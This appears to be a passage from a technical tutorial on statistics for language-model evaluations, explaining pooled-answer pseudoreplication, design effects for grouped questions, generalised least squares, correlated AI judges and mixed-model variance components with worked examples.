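For n = 10 and ρ = 0.3, the bracket is 0.53 instead of 0.10. Nadeau and Bengio use the fraction of the data in each test set as a rough value for ρ. In the published version of their paper, they tried the uncorrected and corrected tests on 500 small datasets drawn from a collection of letter images. The uncorrected test rejected true hypotheses far more often than the intended 10%. The corrected test's rejection rate was usually close to 10% or slightly below.

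Such a guess can also be too high. With a fifth of the data in each test set, it implies that repeated splits can never reduce noise more than five independent evaluations would. In Eve and colleagues' experiments, 20 splits reduced the noise from the test data as much as a test set up to 11 times as large would. *Beyond Differences* (2026), however, applies Nadeau and Bengio's correction to models trained with different seeds and concludes that the amount of test data, rather than the number of seeds, limits which differences its comparisons can detect.

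Evaluators of language models usually have a mark for every question. If the questions are independent draws, the differences between the marks show how much of the error comes from the choice of questions. But they don't show an error common to every mark, such as a grader's leniency.

### Pooling the answers of several runs

An evaluator who has the individual marks might mistakenly pool them and apply the usual formula to the total number of answers. Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026), in *GYROval*, cite the term "sacrificial pseudoreplication" for this mistake of treating repeated measurements of one thing as measurements of different things. Zhou and colleagues measured its effect in both directions.

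Their 99 problems came from LeetCode, a programming practice website. Each model attempted every problem five times with a detailed prompt and five times with a minimal one, and the website's own judge marked all 15,840 answers. For the detailed prompt, Zhou and colleagues calculated the usual interval from each model's 495 pooled answers and compared it with two others. To get the interval for new problems, they redrew the 99 problems at random 2,000 times, along with their answers, and measured how much the score changed. The interval for the fixed set used only the variation between answers to the same problem.

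At the median, the pooled interval was 2.05 times too narrow for new problems and 1.96 times too wide for the fixed set. These medians cover 14 of the 16 models because the settings for the other two weren't comparable. The table gives the full width of each interval, in percentage points, for three of the 14.

| Model | Correlation ρ | Pooled interval | Interval for new problems | Interval for the fixed set |
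|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.59 | 6.9 | 13.3 | 4.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.78 | 8.6 | 18.2 | 4.1 |
| Qwen-Turbo | 0.95 | 8.4 | 18.6 | 1.9 |

To see why one interval can be wrong in both directions, let B be the part of a mark's variance that comes from the question and W the part that comes from the answer. With N questions and n runs, the variance of the score is as follows.

| Calculation | Variance |
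|---|---|
| Pooled answers | (B + W)/(Nn) |
| Correct for new questions | B/N + W/(Nn) |
| Correct for the fixed set | W/(Nn) |

The correlation between two answers to the same problem is ρ = B/(B + W). Pooling divides B by 495 although there are only 99 problems, which makes the interval too narrow for new problems by a factor of √[1 + (n − 1)ρ], the square root of the design effect. For the fixed set, B shouldn't be included, so the pooled interval is too wide by a factor of 1/√(1 − ρ).

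At the median correlation of 0.744, both formulas give a factor of 2.0, close to what Zhou and colleagues measured. They match only because there were five runs and ρ was close to 0.75. With ten runs, the interval would be 2.8 times too narrow for new problems but still 2.0 times too wide for the fixed set. Across models, the factor ranged only from 1.94 to 2.22 for new problems, but from 1.55 to 4.50 for the fixed set, because 1/√(1 − ρ) rises steeply as ρ approaches 1.

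Zhou and colleagues also simulated 1,000 datasets for each of three models. The pooled 95% interval contained the true accuracy on new problems in 60% to 72% of the datasets, and the accuracy on the fixed set of problems in almost all of them. The simulations assume that a model's answers to a given problem are independent, so they confirm the arithmetic but don't test that assumption.

The minimal prompt gave a similar median correlation, 0.77, but a different temperature might not. The study mostly used a temperature of 0.3, which is lower than the 0.6 to 1.0 common in evaluations that sample many answers per problem. A higher temperature makes answers more random, which would probably raise W and lower ρ, making both factors smaller.

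### Groups of related questions

The same arithmetic applies within a single run if its questions come in groups. Here n becomes the number of questions in a group, and ρ becomes the correlation between scores in the same group. Miller drew language-model evaluators' attention to this problem in 2024, with results from Anthropic's models on three benchmarks. The table compares the clustered and naive standard errors, in points.

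| Benchmark | What a group shares | Questions per group | Clustered standard error | Naive standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | Reading passage | 16 | 1.34 | 0.44 | 3.05 |
| RACE-H | Reading passage | 3 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 1.10 |
| MGSM | One mathematics question in ten languages | 10 | 1.62 | 0.86 | 1.88 |

If we assume the groups in each benchmark are equal in size, the ratios imply within-group correlations of roughly 0.5 for DROP, 0.1 for RACE-H and 0.3 for MGSM. DROP also has the largest groups. The naive error bar is nearly right for RACE-H because each passage has few questions and their marks are only weakly correlated.

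Miller's figures compare different benchmarks, whereas Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, changed only the grouping of questions. The questions came from GSM-Symbolic, which turns school mathematics problems into templates and produces many variants of each. Qiu scored a small mathematics model's answers to 100 problems at a time, drawn from as many as 100 templates or as few as 10. After 1,000 draws for each number of templates, Qiu counted how often the naive interval contained the model's score on the whole pool of problems. The last column below shows the coverage that the design effect predicts with Qiu's estimated correlation of 0.74.

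| Templates × variants | Standard deviation of the score | Measured coverage | Predicted coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.7 points | 99% | 95% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.9 points | 92% | 86% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.6 points | 69% | 68% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.2 points | 51% | 52% |

The naive interval was about 13.5 points wide in every row, while the true spread more than tripled. The prediction is good for the concentrated draws but too pessimistic for the others, because drawing 100 of only 250 templates without repeats makes the scores vary less than the formula assumes. When Qiu multiplied the width of the naive interval for the grouped draws by the square root of the design effect, using a correlation estimated from other questions, the interval's coverage rose to 93–98%.

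On SWE-bench Verified, the correlation between tasks from the same software repository was much smaller, about 0.03 for the median of 129 publicly submitted systems. Coverage was 95% for 40 tasks drawn at random and fell to 83% when all 40 came from one repository. The simple formula overstated the increase in the standard deviation, predicting a factor of 1.57 when the median was 1.16. Only three repositories have at least 40 tasks, and one of them has barely more than 40, so there was little room for the scores to vary.

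Even a small correlation can greatly reduce the effective sample size when groups are large. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) considers tests that attack a model with prompts written from a limited number of templates. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, and the effective number of prompts is 29% of the actual number. According to the paper, this effective number is only an approximation based on variance, so using it in an exact formula for proportions doesn't make the result exact.

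A benchmark can provide very little information when its questions come in large, highly correlated groups. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark of industrial maintenance decisions, has about 45 questions for each underlying rule, and the correlation between questions that share a rule is 0.87 to 0.91 across 30 models. The design effect is about 40, so the benchmark provides roughly as much information as 130 independent questions. For a model that scores 75%, the 95% interval is ±1.2 points if the questions are treated as independent and ±7.5 points after correcting for the correlation.

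## How does generalised least squares use the covariance matrix?

Generalised least squares (GLS) uses the covariance matrix V to replace the plain average of the runs with a weighted average that relies less on runs whose errors overlap. An evaluator who knows V can instead keep the plain average and use V to calculate its true standard error. Correcting the standard error usually matters more, because reweighting improves the estimate much only when the runs differ greatly in precision or in how much error they share.

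### A model for several runs

The equation yₖ = θ + eₖ describes one run at a time. For all n runs together, statisticians write

y = Xβ + e

Here y is the column of n scores and e is the column of their errors, which average zero and have covariance matrix V. The column β lists the unknown quantities. The matrix X has a row for each run and a column for each unknown, and each entry is the weight of that unknown in that run's score.

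With only one capability to estimate, β contains just θ, and X is a column of 1s, written **1**. X might also have a second column, with a 1 for each run in which the system could use a calculator and a 0 for the others. The second entry of β would then be the effect of calculator access on the score.

### Ordinary least squares

Ordinary least squares (OLS) chooses the values of the unknowns that minimise the sum of the squared differences between the actual scores and the predicted ones. The solution is

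b = (X'X)⁻¹X'y

where X' is X with its rows and columns swapped, and ⁻¹ marks the inverse of a matrix, the equivalent of dividing by it. If X is a column of 1s, X'X equals n and X'y is the sum of the scores, so b is the plain average.

To find the variance of b, replace y with Xβ + e. The estimate becomes β + (X'X)⁻¹X'e, so its error is a weighted sum of the runs' errors. This error averages zero whatever V is, which means that correlation between runs doesn't bias OLS. It does affect the variance:

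true variance of OLS = (X'X)⁻¹X'VX(X'X)⁻¹

The naive error bar comes from a shorter formula, σ²(X'X)⁻¹, which most statistical software uses by default. The two formulas agree if V has σ² in every diagonal entry and zeros elsewhere. For a plain average, the true formula gives the sum of all entries of V divided by n², and the naive formula gives σ²/n. An evaluator can therefore correct the error bar of a plain average without changing the average.

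### Generalised least squares

OLS counts every run's deviation separately, even when two runs deviate together because they share a prompt. GLS allows for this by minimising

(y − Xb)'V⁻¹(y − Xb)

instead of the plain sum of squares. The solution and its variance are

b = (X'V⁻¹X)⁻¹X'V⁻¹y

variance of GLS = (X'V⁻¹X)⁻¹

These formulas amount to a procedure with two steps.

1. Replace the scores with combinations of scores whose errors are uncorrelated and all have a variance of 1. In symbols, find a matrix P for which PVP' has 1s on its diagonal and 0s elsewhere, and multiply both y and X by it.
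2. Apply OLS to the transformed data. Their errors now meet the assumptions behind the naive formula, so its error bar is correct. Because P'P = V⁻¹, putting PX and Py into the OLS formula gives the GLS formula.

With one capability, the GLS estimate is a weighted average of the scores:

weights = V⁻¹**1**/(**1**'V⁻¹**1**)

variance = 1/(**1**'V⁻¹**1**)

The weight of a run is the sum of its row in V⁻¹, the inverse of the covariance matrix, divided by the sum of all the entries in V⁻¹. The variance of the estimate is 1 divided by that total. The weights add up to 1, though some can be negative when strongly correlated runs have very different variances. They depend only on V, so an evaluator can fix them before seeing any scores.

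Particle physicists use the same weights to combine measurements of a single quantity, such as the mass of the top quark. They call the result the best linear unbiased estimate, or BLUE.

### Three runs, two of them with the same prompt

Suppose three runs score 70, 72 and 64, and the error in each score has a standard deviation of 3 points. Runs 1 and 2 use the same prompt, and their errors have a correlation of 0.8. Run 3 uses a different prompt, and its error is uncorrelated with theirs. The target is accuracy on the benchmark's own questions with any reasonable prompt, so using the same questions in every run adds no error.

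Each variance is 3² = 9, and the covariance of runs 1 and 2 is 0.8 × 3 × 3 = 7.2.

| V | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Run 1** | 9 | 7.2 | 0 |
| **Run 2** | 7.2 | 9 | 0 |
| **Run 3** | 0 | 0 | 9 |

The plain average is 206/3 = 68.7. The naive formula gives a variance of 9/3 = 3 and a standard error of 1.73. But the entries of V add up to 41.4, so the true variance is 41.4/9 = 4.6 and the true standard error is 2.14. If the errors are normal, a naive 95% interval would contain the true value only 89% of the time.

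To apply GLS, the evaluator first needs combinations of runs whose errors are uncorrelated. The sum and difference of runs 1 and 2 have uncorrelated errors because the two runs have equal error variances. The error of the sum has a variance of 9 + 9 + 2 × 7.2 = 32.4, so dividing the sum by √32.4 ≈ 5.69 gives its error a variance of 1. The error of the difference has a variance of 9 + 9 − 2 × 7.2 = 3.6, so the evaluator divides the difference by √3.6 ≈ 1.90.

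| Combination | Value | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| (Run 1 + run 2)/5.69 | 24.95 | 0.351 × θ |
| (Run 1 − run 2)/1.90 | −1.05 | 0 × θ |
| Run 3/3 | 21.33 | 0.333 × θ |

The difference between runs 1 and 2 contains no information about θ, because θ cancels out. OLS on the transformed data multiplies each value by its multiple of θ, adds up the results and divides by the sum of the squared multiples:

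(8.77 + 0 + 7.11)/(0.1235 + 0 + 0.1111) = 67.7

Averaging runs 1 and 2 first is a shorter way to get the same answer. Their average is 71, with an error variance of 32.4/4 = 8.1, and run 3 has a score of 64, with a variance of 9. Weighting these two independent numbers by the inverse of their variances gives the average a weight of 0.53, or 0.26 for each of its runs, and run 3 a weight of 0.47. The variance of the result is 1/(1/8.1 + 1/9) = 4.26.

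| Method | Weights | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average, naive formula | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 68.7 | 1.73 (too small) |
| Plain average, true formula | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 68.7 | 2.14 |
| GLS | 0.26, 0.26, 0.47 | 67.7 | 2.06 |

Most of the correction is to the standard error. Using the correct formula makes it 24% larger, and changing the weights then makes it only 4% smaller. The estimate moves by one point, about half a standard error.

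A higher correlation wouldn't change this result much. In *Designing Independent Variation*, a paper on price experiments, Cadahia Delgado (2026) finds that with the same arrangement and a correlation of 0.9, GLS weights give an estimate with 8.7% less variance than the plain average. Even if runs 1 and 2 had identical errors, GLS would reduce the variance by only 10% and the standard error by about 5%. An evaluator with a few runs like these can therefore use the plain average and lose little precision, provided the error bar is calculated correctly.

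The inverse of the variance is a convenient measure of how much each run contributes. Valassi and Chierici (2013), in *Information and treatment of unknown correlations in the combination of measurements*, point out that for normal errors it equals the Fisher information, a standard measure of how much data reveal about an unknown quantity. Information from independent groups of measurements can be added together. In the example, run 1 alone provides 1/9 = 0.111. Run 2, with the same prompt, adds only 0.012, while run 3, with a new prompt, adds 0.111, nine times as much.

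Additivity also means an evaluator can combine correlated runs group by group, as in the shorter calculation above. Valassi and Chierici check this with one independent measurement and two correlated ones. They get 100.00 ± 2.45 whether they combine the correlated pair first or combine all three at once with the full covariance matrix.

### Aitken's theorem

The mathematician Alexander Aitken introduced GLS in *On Least Squares and Linear Combination of Observations* (1935). The theorem that bears his name states that no other linear unbiased estimate has a smaller variance. Pötscher and Preinerstorfer (2022), in *A Modern Gauss-Markov Theorem?*, set out its conditions precisely:

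- The scores follow y = Xβ + e, where X is fixed and none of its columns is a weighted sum of the others.
- The errors average zero.
- The evaluator knows V, at least up to a constant factor, and every weighted sum of the runs has some error.
- The competing estimate is linear, meaning that it is a weighted sum of the scores with weights fixed in advance, and it is unbiased for every possible β.

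The errors don't have to be normally distributed. Multiplying V by a constant changes the standard error but not the weights. If all the variances and covariances in the example were twice as large, the weights would still be 0.26, 0.26 and 0.47, but the standard error would be 2.92.

To prove the theorem, we write the GLS estimate as Ay, where A = (X'V⁻¹X)⁻¹X'V⁻¹. We can write any other linear estimate as (A + C)y for some matrix C.

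1. The average of the other estimate is (A + C)Xβ. Since AX is the identity matrix (the matrix equivalent of the number 1), this equals β + CXβ. The estimate is unbiased for every β only if CX = 0.
2. The variance of the other estimate is (A + C)V(A + C)', which expands to AVA' + CVC' + AVC' + CVA'.
3. The term AVC' equals (X'V⁻¹X)⁻¹X'C'. Because X'C' is CX with its rows and columns swapped, it is zero, and so is CVA'.
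4. What remains is the GLS variance plus CVC'. The added term is the covariance matrix of Ce, and variances can't be negative. It is zero only if C is zero, in which case the other estimate is GLS.

*WIMLE* (2026), a paper on training AI systems for control tasks, uses this argument to justify weighting each data point by the inverse of its variance. This is GLS with every off-diagonal entry of V set to zero.

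With one capability, the theorem means that under the GLS weights, every run's error has the same covariance with the estimate's error. In the three-run example, this covariance is 4.26. With the plain average, it is 5.4 for runs 1 and 2 but 3 for run 3, so shifting weight to run 3 lowers the estimate's variance until the covariances are equal.

The theorem needs its restriction to linear estimates. The econometrician Bruce Hansen argued that the restriction could be dropped, which would make GLS at least as good as any unbiased estimate, but Pötscher and Preinerstorfer show that it can't. Hansen's main version requires an estimate to be unbiased under every possible covariance matrix, and they prove that only linear estimates meet that requirement. If an estimate has to be unbiased only under the actual V, some nonlinear estimates can beat GLS for certain designs and error distributions.

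If the errors are normal, GLS has the smallest variance of any unbiased estimate, linear or not. The part of a run's error that comes from answer sampling is usually close to normal, because the score is an average of many marks, but the part that comes from the prompt may not be. For instance, if one prompt in ten confuses the system about the answer format, most runs will have small errors and a few will have very large ones. GLS would still be the best linear estimate, but a nonlinear method that gives less weight to outliers might do better.

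### When the plain average is already the best

When estimating a single capability, GLS and OLS give the same estimate exactly when every row of the covariance matrix V has the same sum. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) state this condition in *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning*, one of the few papers that apply GLS by name to repeated answers from a language model.

Suppose every row of V adds up to c, so V**1** = c**1**. Multiplying both sides by V⁻¹ and dividing by c gives V⁻¹**1** = **1**/c. The rows of V⁻¹ therefore have equal sums too, and since those sums determine the weights, every run gets a weight of 1/n. The same steps in reverse show that equal weights require equal row sums. The generalised least squares estimate and the plain mean then both have variance c/n.

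Runs with equal variances and equal correlations meet the condition. In the first section's three-run matrix, for example, every row adds up to 10, so the plain average is the best linear estimate. Runs with unequal variances can also meet it if the noisier runs are less correlated with the rest. For example, run 1 could have a variance of 4, and runs 2 and 3 could each have a variance of 3. If run 1 has a covariance of 1 with each of the other runs, and runs 2 and 3 have a covariance of 2 with each other, every row adds up to 6.

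Balanced designs also meet the condition. Suppose an evaluator runs each combination of three prompts and two graders once. Each of the six runs shares its prompt with one other run and its grader with two others. If the prompt effects all have the same variance, and so do the grader effects, the rows of V have equal sums and GLS changes only the error bar.

The weights start to matter when the runs are unbalanced. The table extends the example to two prompts, keeping the standard deviation at 3 and the correlation between runs with the same prompt at 0.8.

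| Runs with each prompt | Naive standard error | True standard error of the plain average | Standard error of GLS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | 1.73 | 2.14 | 2.06 |
| 5 and 5 | 0.95 | 1.94 | 1.94 |
| 7 and 3 | 0.95 | 2.09 | 1.95 |
| 9 and 1 | 0.95 | 2.47 | 2.02 |

When nine of the ten runs use one prompt, GLS gives the remaining run a weight of 0.45 and has an 18% lower standard error than the plain average. The plain average of these ten runs is less accurate than that of the original three, because 90% of its weight is on a single prompt. With the correct V, extra runs can't make GLS less accurate, since it can give them zero weight. With only two prompts, GLS can't bring the standard error below 1.90, because the prompt effects alone contribute a variance of 7.2/2 = 3.6.

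#### Errors that every run shares

An error common to all the runs doesn't change the best weights. Suppose it adds the same amount, a, to every entry of V. For any weights w that add up to 1, the variance of the weighted average rises from w'Vw to w'Vw + a. The increase is the same for all such weights, so the same weights still minimise the variance.

This applies to shared questions. If the target in the three-run example is generalised accuracy, the choice of questions might add 4 to every entry of V. The GLS weights stay at 0.26, 0.26 and 0.47, and the estimate stays at 67.7. Its variance rises from 4.26 to 8.26, giving a standard error of 2.87, compared with 2.93 for the plain average. The advantage of GLS shrinks to 2% because no weighting of the runs can reduce the added error.

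An evaluator can therefore leave out a common error when calculating the weights and add its variance at the end. *Combination of measurements and the BLUE method* (2016) describes a similar shortcut for measurements in physics. Clare, Koo and Davies (2012), in *Evaluation of Measurement Comparisons Using Generalised Least Squares*, prove a more general result for laboratories that measure the same objects. They show that including each laboratory's known systematic error in the GLS fit gives the same estimates and variances as accounting for it afterwards. Metrologists had disagreed about which method to use.

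Forgetting to add the common error at the end, however, would seriously understate the standard error, giving 2.06 instead of 2.87 in the example.

#### Models with several unknowns

When X has more than one column, equal row sums in V don't guarantee that OLS and GLS agree. According to *A rigorous introduction to linear models* (2021), they agree if and only if the columns of V⁻¹X and X span the same space, meaning that each column of one matrix is a weighted sum of the columns of the other.

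GLS and OLS give identical estimates when all the runs have the same variance, every pair of runs has the same correlation, and the model includes a column of 1s, whatever the other columns contain. *Optimal variance estimation without estimating the mean function* (2013) relies on this result in a different setting. The quantities it combines have correlations of about two thirds when the underlying noise is normal, but switching from OLS to GLS wouldn't change its estimates.

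### Weights can't create information

Aitken's theorem also sets a lower limit of 1/(**1**'V⁻¹**1**) on the variance of any unbiased weighted average of a given set of runs. If the correlations are equal, the plain average already reaches this limit, so ten runs equivalent to 2.7 independent ones are still equivalent to 2.7 after weighting.

Research on panels of AI judges shows that it is hard to overcome shared errors by combining the same opinions differently. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families. On three datasets of language puzzles, each judge labelled 1,000 items, and Kohli took the majority label of 100 human annotators as the correct answer. In one of these, MNLI, the judges decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. On a fourth dataset, RewardBench, they chose the better of two responses.

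On MNLI, any two judges' errors had a correlation of 0.39 on average. The formula for the effective number gives 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2, so the nine judges were equivalent to about two independent ones. Kohli simulated judges with the same error rates as the real ones, at three levels of difficulty, but with independent errors. The simulated judges' majority vote was right 94.0% of the time, while the real panel was right 72.0% of the time, hardly more often than its best member.

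Kohli then tried three alternatives to the majority vote. The Dawid–Skene method estimates each judge's error rates from the pattern of votes, without knowing the correct answers. Accuracy weighting gives more weight to judges who did well on other items. Inverse-correlation weighting is the closest to GLS, because it bases the weights on the inverse of the judges' correlation matrix. The table gives the percentage of items that each method got right.

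| Method | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 72.0 | 77.7 | 88.7 | 92.7 |
| Dawid–Skene | 70.7 | 77.6 | 89.5 | 92.7 |
| Accuracy weighting | 72.2 | 77.7 | 88.7 | 92.7 |
| Inverse-correlation weighting | 72.4 | 78.4 | 86.2 | 94.1 |
| Best single judge | 71.8 | 84.2 | 91.2 | 95.5 |
| Simulated independent judges | 94.0 | 91.7 | 96.3 | 99.5 |

Dawid–Skene and accuracy weighting closed at most 11% of the gap between the majority vote and the simulated independent judges. Inverse-correlation weighting closed 20.6% of the gap on RewardBench, but on AlphaNLI it was 2.5 points worse than the majority vote. Kohli suggests that the weights overfitted the correlations in the data used to estimate them. Aitken's theorem assumes that V is known, so its guarantee doesn't extend to weights based on an estimate of V.

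These are votes on single items rather than averages of scores, so the results don't measure how well GLS would combine evaluation runs. GLS minimises the squared error of an average, whereas a vote is either right or wrong. Yu and colleagues make the same distinction and conclude that the optimality of GLS doesn't carry over to majority voting.

The judges also weren't unbiased measurements of one quantity. Some were more accurate than others, which is how the best judge could beat the panel by 6.5 points on SNLI. If the runs are unbiased and V is known, GLS is at least as precise as the best single run, because it can give that run all the weight. The effective number is the part of Kohli's study that does apply to averages, because it describes the variance of the judges' average error rate.

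Yu and colleagues' experiments are consistent with the equal-row-sum condition, although they also concern votes. They took eight answers per question from each of five open models on 12 benchmarks and weighted the votes by accuracy. When all eight answers came from the same prompt, they were nearly interchangeable, and weighting changed the vote's accuracy by between −0.7 and +1.8 points. When each answer came from a different prompt, weighting helped more where the prompts' accuracies varied more. It added an average of 4.4 points in the seven model-benchmark combinations with the most variation, and 1.1 points in the other 53. All these gains are optimistic, because the weights were set and tested on the same questions.

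Using different prompts also made the errors less alike. On GSM8K, the average correlation between answers fell from 0.48 to 0.31, which raises the effective number of independent answers among the eight from about 1.8 to 2.5. Reweighting cannot raise this number when the answers are equally correlated.

New judges can add information in the same way. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested ten judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, using five open models with two prompts each. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.21, so the ten were worth about 3.5 independent judges. On a set of 400 items, six leading commercial models were worth only 1.9 independent judges, but adding five of the open judges raised this to 3.8 because the two groups tended to make different mistakes.

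However, the larger panel's majority vote was right on 91.5% of the items, compared with 93.3% for a panel of three commercial models equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. A weaker judge can reduce the variance of an average error rate while still adding wrong votes.

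## How can the covariance matrix be estimated, and which further runs would help?

An evaluator can estimate the covariance matrix V from one set of runs by recording what the runs share. If every pair of runs that shares a prompt has the same covariance, and likewise for seeds and graders, a few variances determine the whole matrix. The evaluator can also use these variances to work out which additions would improve the capability estimate. New prompts, graders or questions often help far more than further runs of the same kind.

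### Why the scores alone don't determine V

For n runs, V contains n variances and n(n − 1)/2 different covariances, for a total of n(n + 1)/2 unknowns. With 20 runs, there are 20 scores and 210 unknowns.

Multiplying the deviations of runs j and k from the average score, (yⱼ − ȳ)(yₖ − ȳ), doesn't give a usable estimate of their covariance. The variance of the average is the sum of all the entries in the covariance matrix divided by n². With this estimate, the entries add up to the square of the sum of the deviations. Deviations from an average always sum to zero, so the estimated standard error would be zero whatever the scores were. GLS couldn't use the estimate either, because the resulting matrix has no inverse.

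The missing information has to come from the design of the evaluation. Suppose each run combines one prompt with one seed, and write the score for prompt i and seed j as

yᵢⱼ = θ + pᵢ + sⱼ + rᵢⱼ

The prompt effects pᵢ, the seed effects sⱼ and the residuals rᵢⱼ are independent draws with variances σₚ², σₛ² and σᵣ². These variances, called the *variance components*, determine every entry of V.

| Pair of runs | Entry of V |
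|---|---|
| A run with itself | σₚ² + σₛ² + σᵣ² |
| Same prompt, different seeds | σₚ² |
| Same seed, different prompts | σₛ² |
| Different prompts and seeds | 0 |

In matrix form,

V = σₚ²ZₚZₚ' + σₛ²ZₛZₛ' + σᵣ²I

Zₚ has a row for each run and a column for each prompt, with a 1 where the run used the prompt and a 0 elsewhere. The product ZₚZₚ' has a 1 for every pair of runs with the same prompt. Zₛ does the same for seeds, and I is the identity matrix. Graders or servers would each add a term of the same form. Lyu, Sisson and Welsh (2024), in *Increasing dimension asymptotics for two-way crossed mixed effect models*, write V this way for any two sources of variation, with a further term for their interaction.

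### Why a mixed model gives the GLS estimate

A regression that contains both fixed quantities, such as θ, and random effects, such as pᵢ and sⱼ, is a *mixed model*. Most researchers who apply GLS to evaluation data do it through a mixed model and don't use the name GLS. The two methods give the same estimate because of the form of the likelihood, which measures how probable the observed scores are under given values of the unknowns. If the effects are normally distributed, the logarithm of the likelihood is, apart from a constant,

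−½ log|V| − ½(y − Xb)'V⁻¹(y − Xb)

where |V| is the determinant of V. Only the second term contains b. Making it as large as possible means minimising (y − Xb)'V⁻¹(y − Xb), which is the GLS criterion. For any given variance components, the mixed model's estimate is therefore the GLS estimate. The software searches for the components that fit best and uses the resulting V, so the method is feasible GLS.

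*Fitting linear mixed-effects models using lme4* (Bates, Mächler and colleagues, 2014) describes lme4, a widely used program for this. In lme4's notation, the model above is `score ~ 1 + (1 | prompt) + (1 | seed)`, where the first 1 stands for θ and each bracketed term adds a random effect.

### An example with four prompts and five seeds

Suppose an evaluator tests a system on 500 fixed questions, using each of four prompts with each of five seeds (a *crossed* design). The evaluator wants to estimate benchmark accuracy with any reasonable prompt. The true standard deviations are 2 points for prompts, 0.5 for seeds and 1 for the residual. The scores below are invented.

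| | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Seed 4 | Seed 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 73.3 | 72.3 | 73.3 | 70.3 | 72.3 | 72.3 |
| Prompt B | 70.1 | 73.1 | 71.1 | 71.1 | 70.1 | 71.1 |
| Prompt C | 69.7 | 69.7 | 67.7 | 67.7 | 68.7 | 68.7 |
| Prompt D | 66.9 | 68.9 | 67.9 | 66.9 | 68.9 | 67.9 |
| **Average** | 70.0 | 71.0 | 70.0 | 69.0 | 70.0 | 70.0 |

The evaluator doesn't know the true standard deviations and estimates them from three *mean squares*.

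1. **Prompts.** The four prompt averages have a sample variance of 12.6/3 = 4.2. Every prompt used the same five seeds, so the seed effects shift all four averages equally and cancel. The variance of the averages therefore estimates σₚ² + σᵣ²/5. Multiplying by 5 gives the mean square, 21, which estimates σᵣ² + 5σₚ².
2. **Seeds.** The five seed averages have a sample variance of 2/4 = 0.5. Multiplying by the four prompts gives a mean square of 2, which estimates σᵣ² + 4σₛ².
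3. **Residual.** Adding a prompt's average to a seed's average and subtracting 70 gives the score to expect if the two effects simply add up. For prompt A and seed 1 this is 72.3, and the actual score is 1 point higher. The squares of all 20 such differences add up to 12. Dividing by (4 − 1)(5 − 1) = 12 gives a mean square of 1, which estimates σᵣ².

The components follow by subtraction.

- σᵣ² = 1
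- σₚ² = (21 − 1)/5 = 4
- σₛ² = (2 − 1)/4 = 0.25

They equal the true values here because the scores were chosen to make the arithmetic easy. To get the variance of the average, we divide each component by the number of separate draws it had:

variance = σₚ²/4 + σₛ²/5 + σᵣ²/20 = 1 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 1.10

The standard error is √1.10, or 1.05 points. An evaluator who treats the 20 scores as independent divides their standard deviation, 2.09, by √20 and gets 0.47. This is less than half the true value because the calculation divides the prompt variance by 20, although there were only four prompts.

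Because the design is balanced, the plain average of 70 is also the GLS estimate.

### Why four prompts need a wider interval

The multiplier 1.96 applies when the evaluator knows the standard error. Here the evaluator has to estimate it, and most of the standard error comes from the prompt component, which is estimated from the differences between four prompts. Only three of those differences are independent, so the estimate has three *degrees of freedom*. If the effects are normal, the prompt mean square averages 21 over repetitions, but 95% of its values fall between 1.5 and 65. The estimated standard error could easily be as low as 0.35 or as high as 1.8.

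The larger multiplier that allows for this comes from the t distribution, and for three degrees of freedom it is 3.18. The variance of the average combines three mean squares, (21 + 2 − 1)/20, and Satterthwaite's approximation gives the combination an effective number of degrees of freedom:

22²/(21²/3 + 2²/4 + 1²/12) = 3.3

The multiplier is then 3.04, and the 95% interval is 70 ± 3.2. A multiplier of 1.96 would give 70 ± 2.1, and an interval calculated that way would contain the true value only about 86% of the time.

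Lyu and colleagues prove that, in a crossed design, the information about one source's variance grows only with the number of levels of that source. More seeds therefore can't make up for having few prompts, because two hundred runs with four prompts still provide only four draws from the population of prompts.

### Restricted maximum likelihood

Mean squares work well when every combination has the same number of runs. If some runs are missing, the formulas above no longer apply, and most analysts use a likelihood method instead.

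Ordinary maximum likelihood underestimates the variance components because it treats the fitted average as the true θ. The average is fitted to the same scores, so their spread around it is smaller than their spread around θ. Dividing the squared deviations by n instead of n − 1 makes a sample variance too small for the same reason. The effect is large with four prompts. For the scores above, maximum likelihood puts the prompt component at 3.0 instead of 4, which lowers the standard error from 1.05 to 0.92.

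*Restricted maximum likelihood*, or REML, avoids most of this bias by using only combinations of the scores that don't depend on θ, such as the difference between two runs. In practice it subtracts ½ log|X'V⁻¹X| from the log-likelihood to account for the information used to estimate the fixed quantities. For a balanced design, REML gives the same estimates as the mean squares, provided none of the estimates is negative. Programs differ in their default method. *Mixed-model Log-likelihood Evaluation Via a Blocked Cholesky Factorization* (2025) describes a mixed-model package for the Julia language that uses maximum likelihood unless the user requests REML.

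A variance estimated from mean squares can be negative. If the seed mean square had been 0.8 instead of 2, the estimated seed component would have been (0.8 − 1)/4 = −0.05. If the effects are normally distributed and the true component is 0.25, the estimate will be negative in about a quarter of repetitions of this design. The usual remedy is to replace a negative estimate with zero, so an estimate of zero from a small design is weak evidence that a source doesn't matter.

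### What needs replication

Neither method can estimate the variance component for a factor that stays the same in every run. If all 20 runs use one prompt, the software will still fit a model without a prompt term and produce a standard error, but that standard error applies only to that prompt.

A design can also vary two sources of variation without separating their effects. If prompt A always goes with grader 1 and prompt B with grader 2, we can estimate only the combined variance of prompts and graders. Crossing prompts with graders, so that each grader marks runs from each prompt, lets us estimate the two variances separately.

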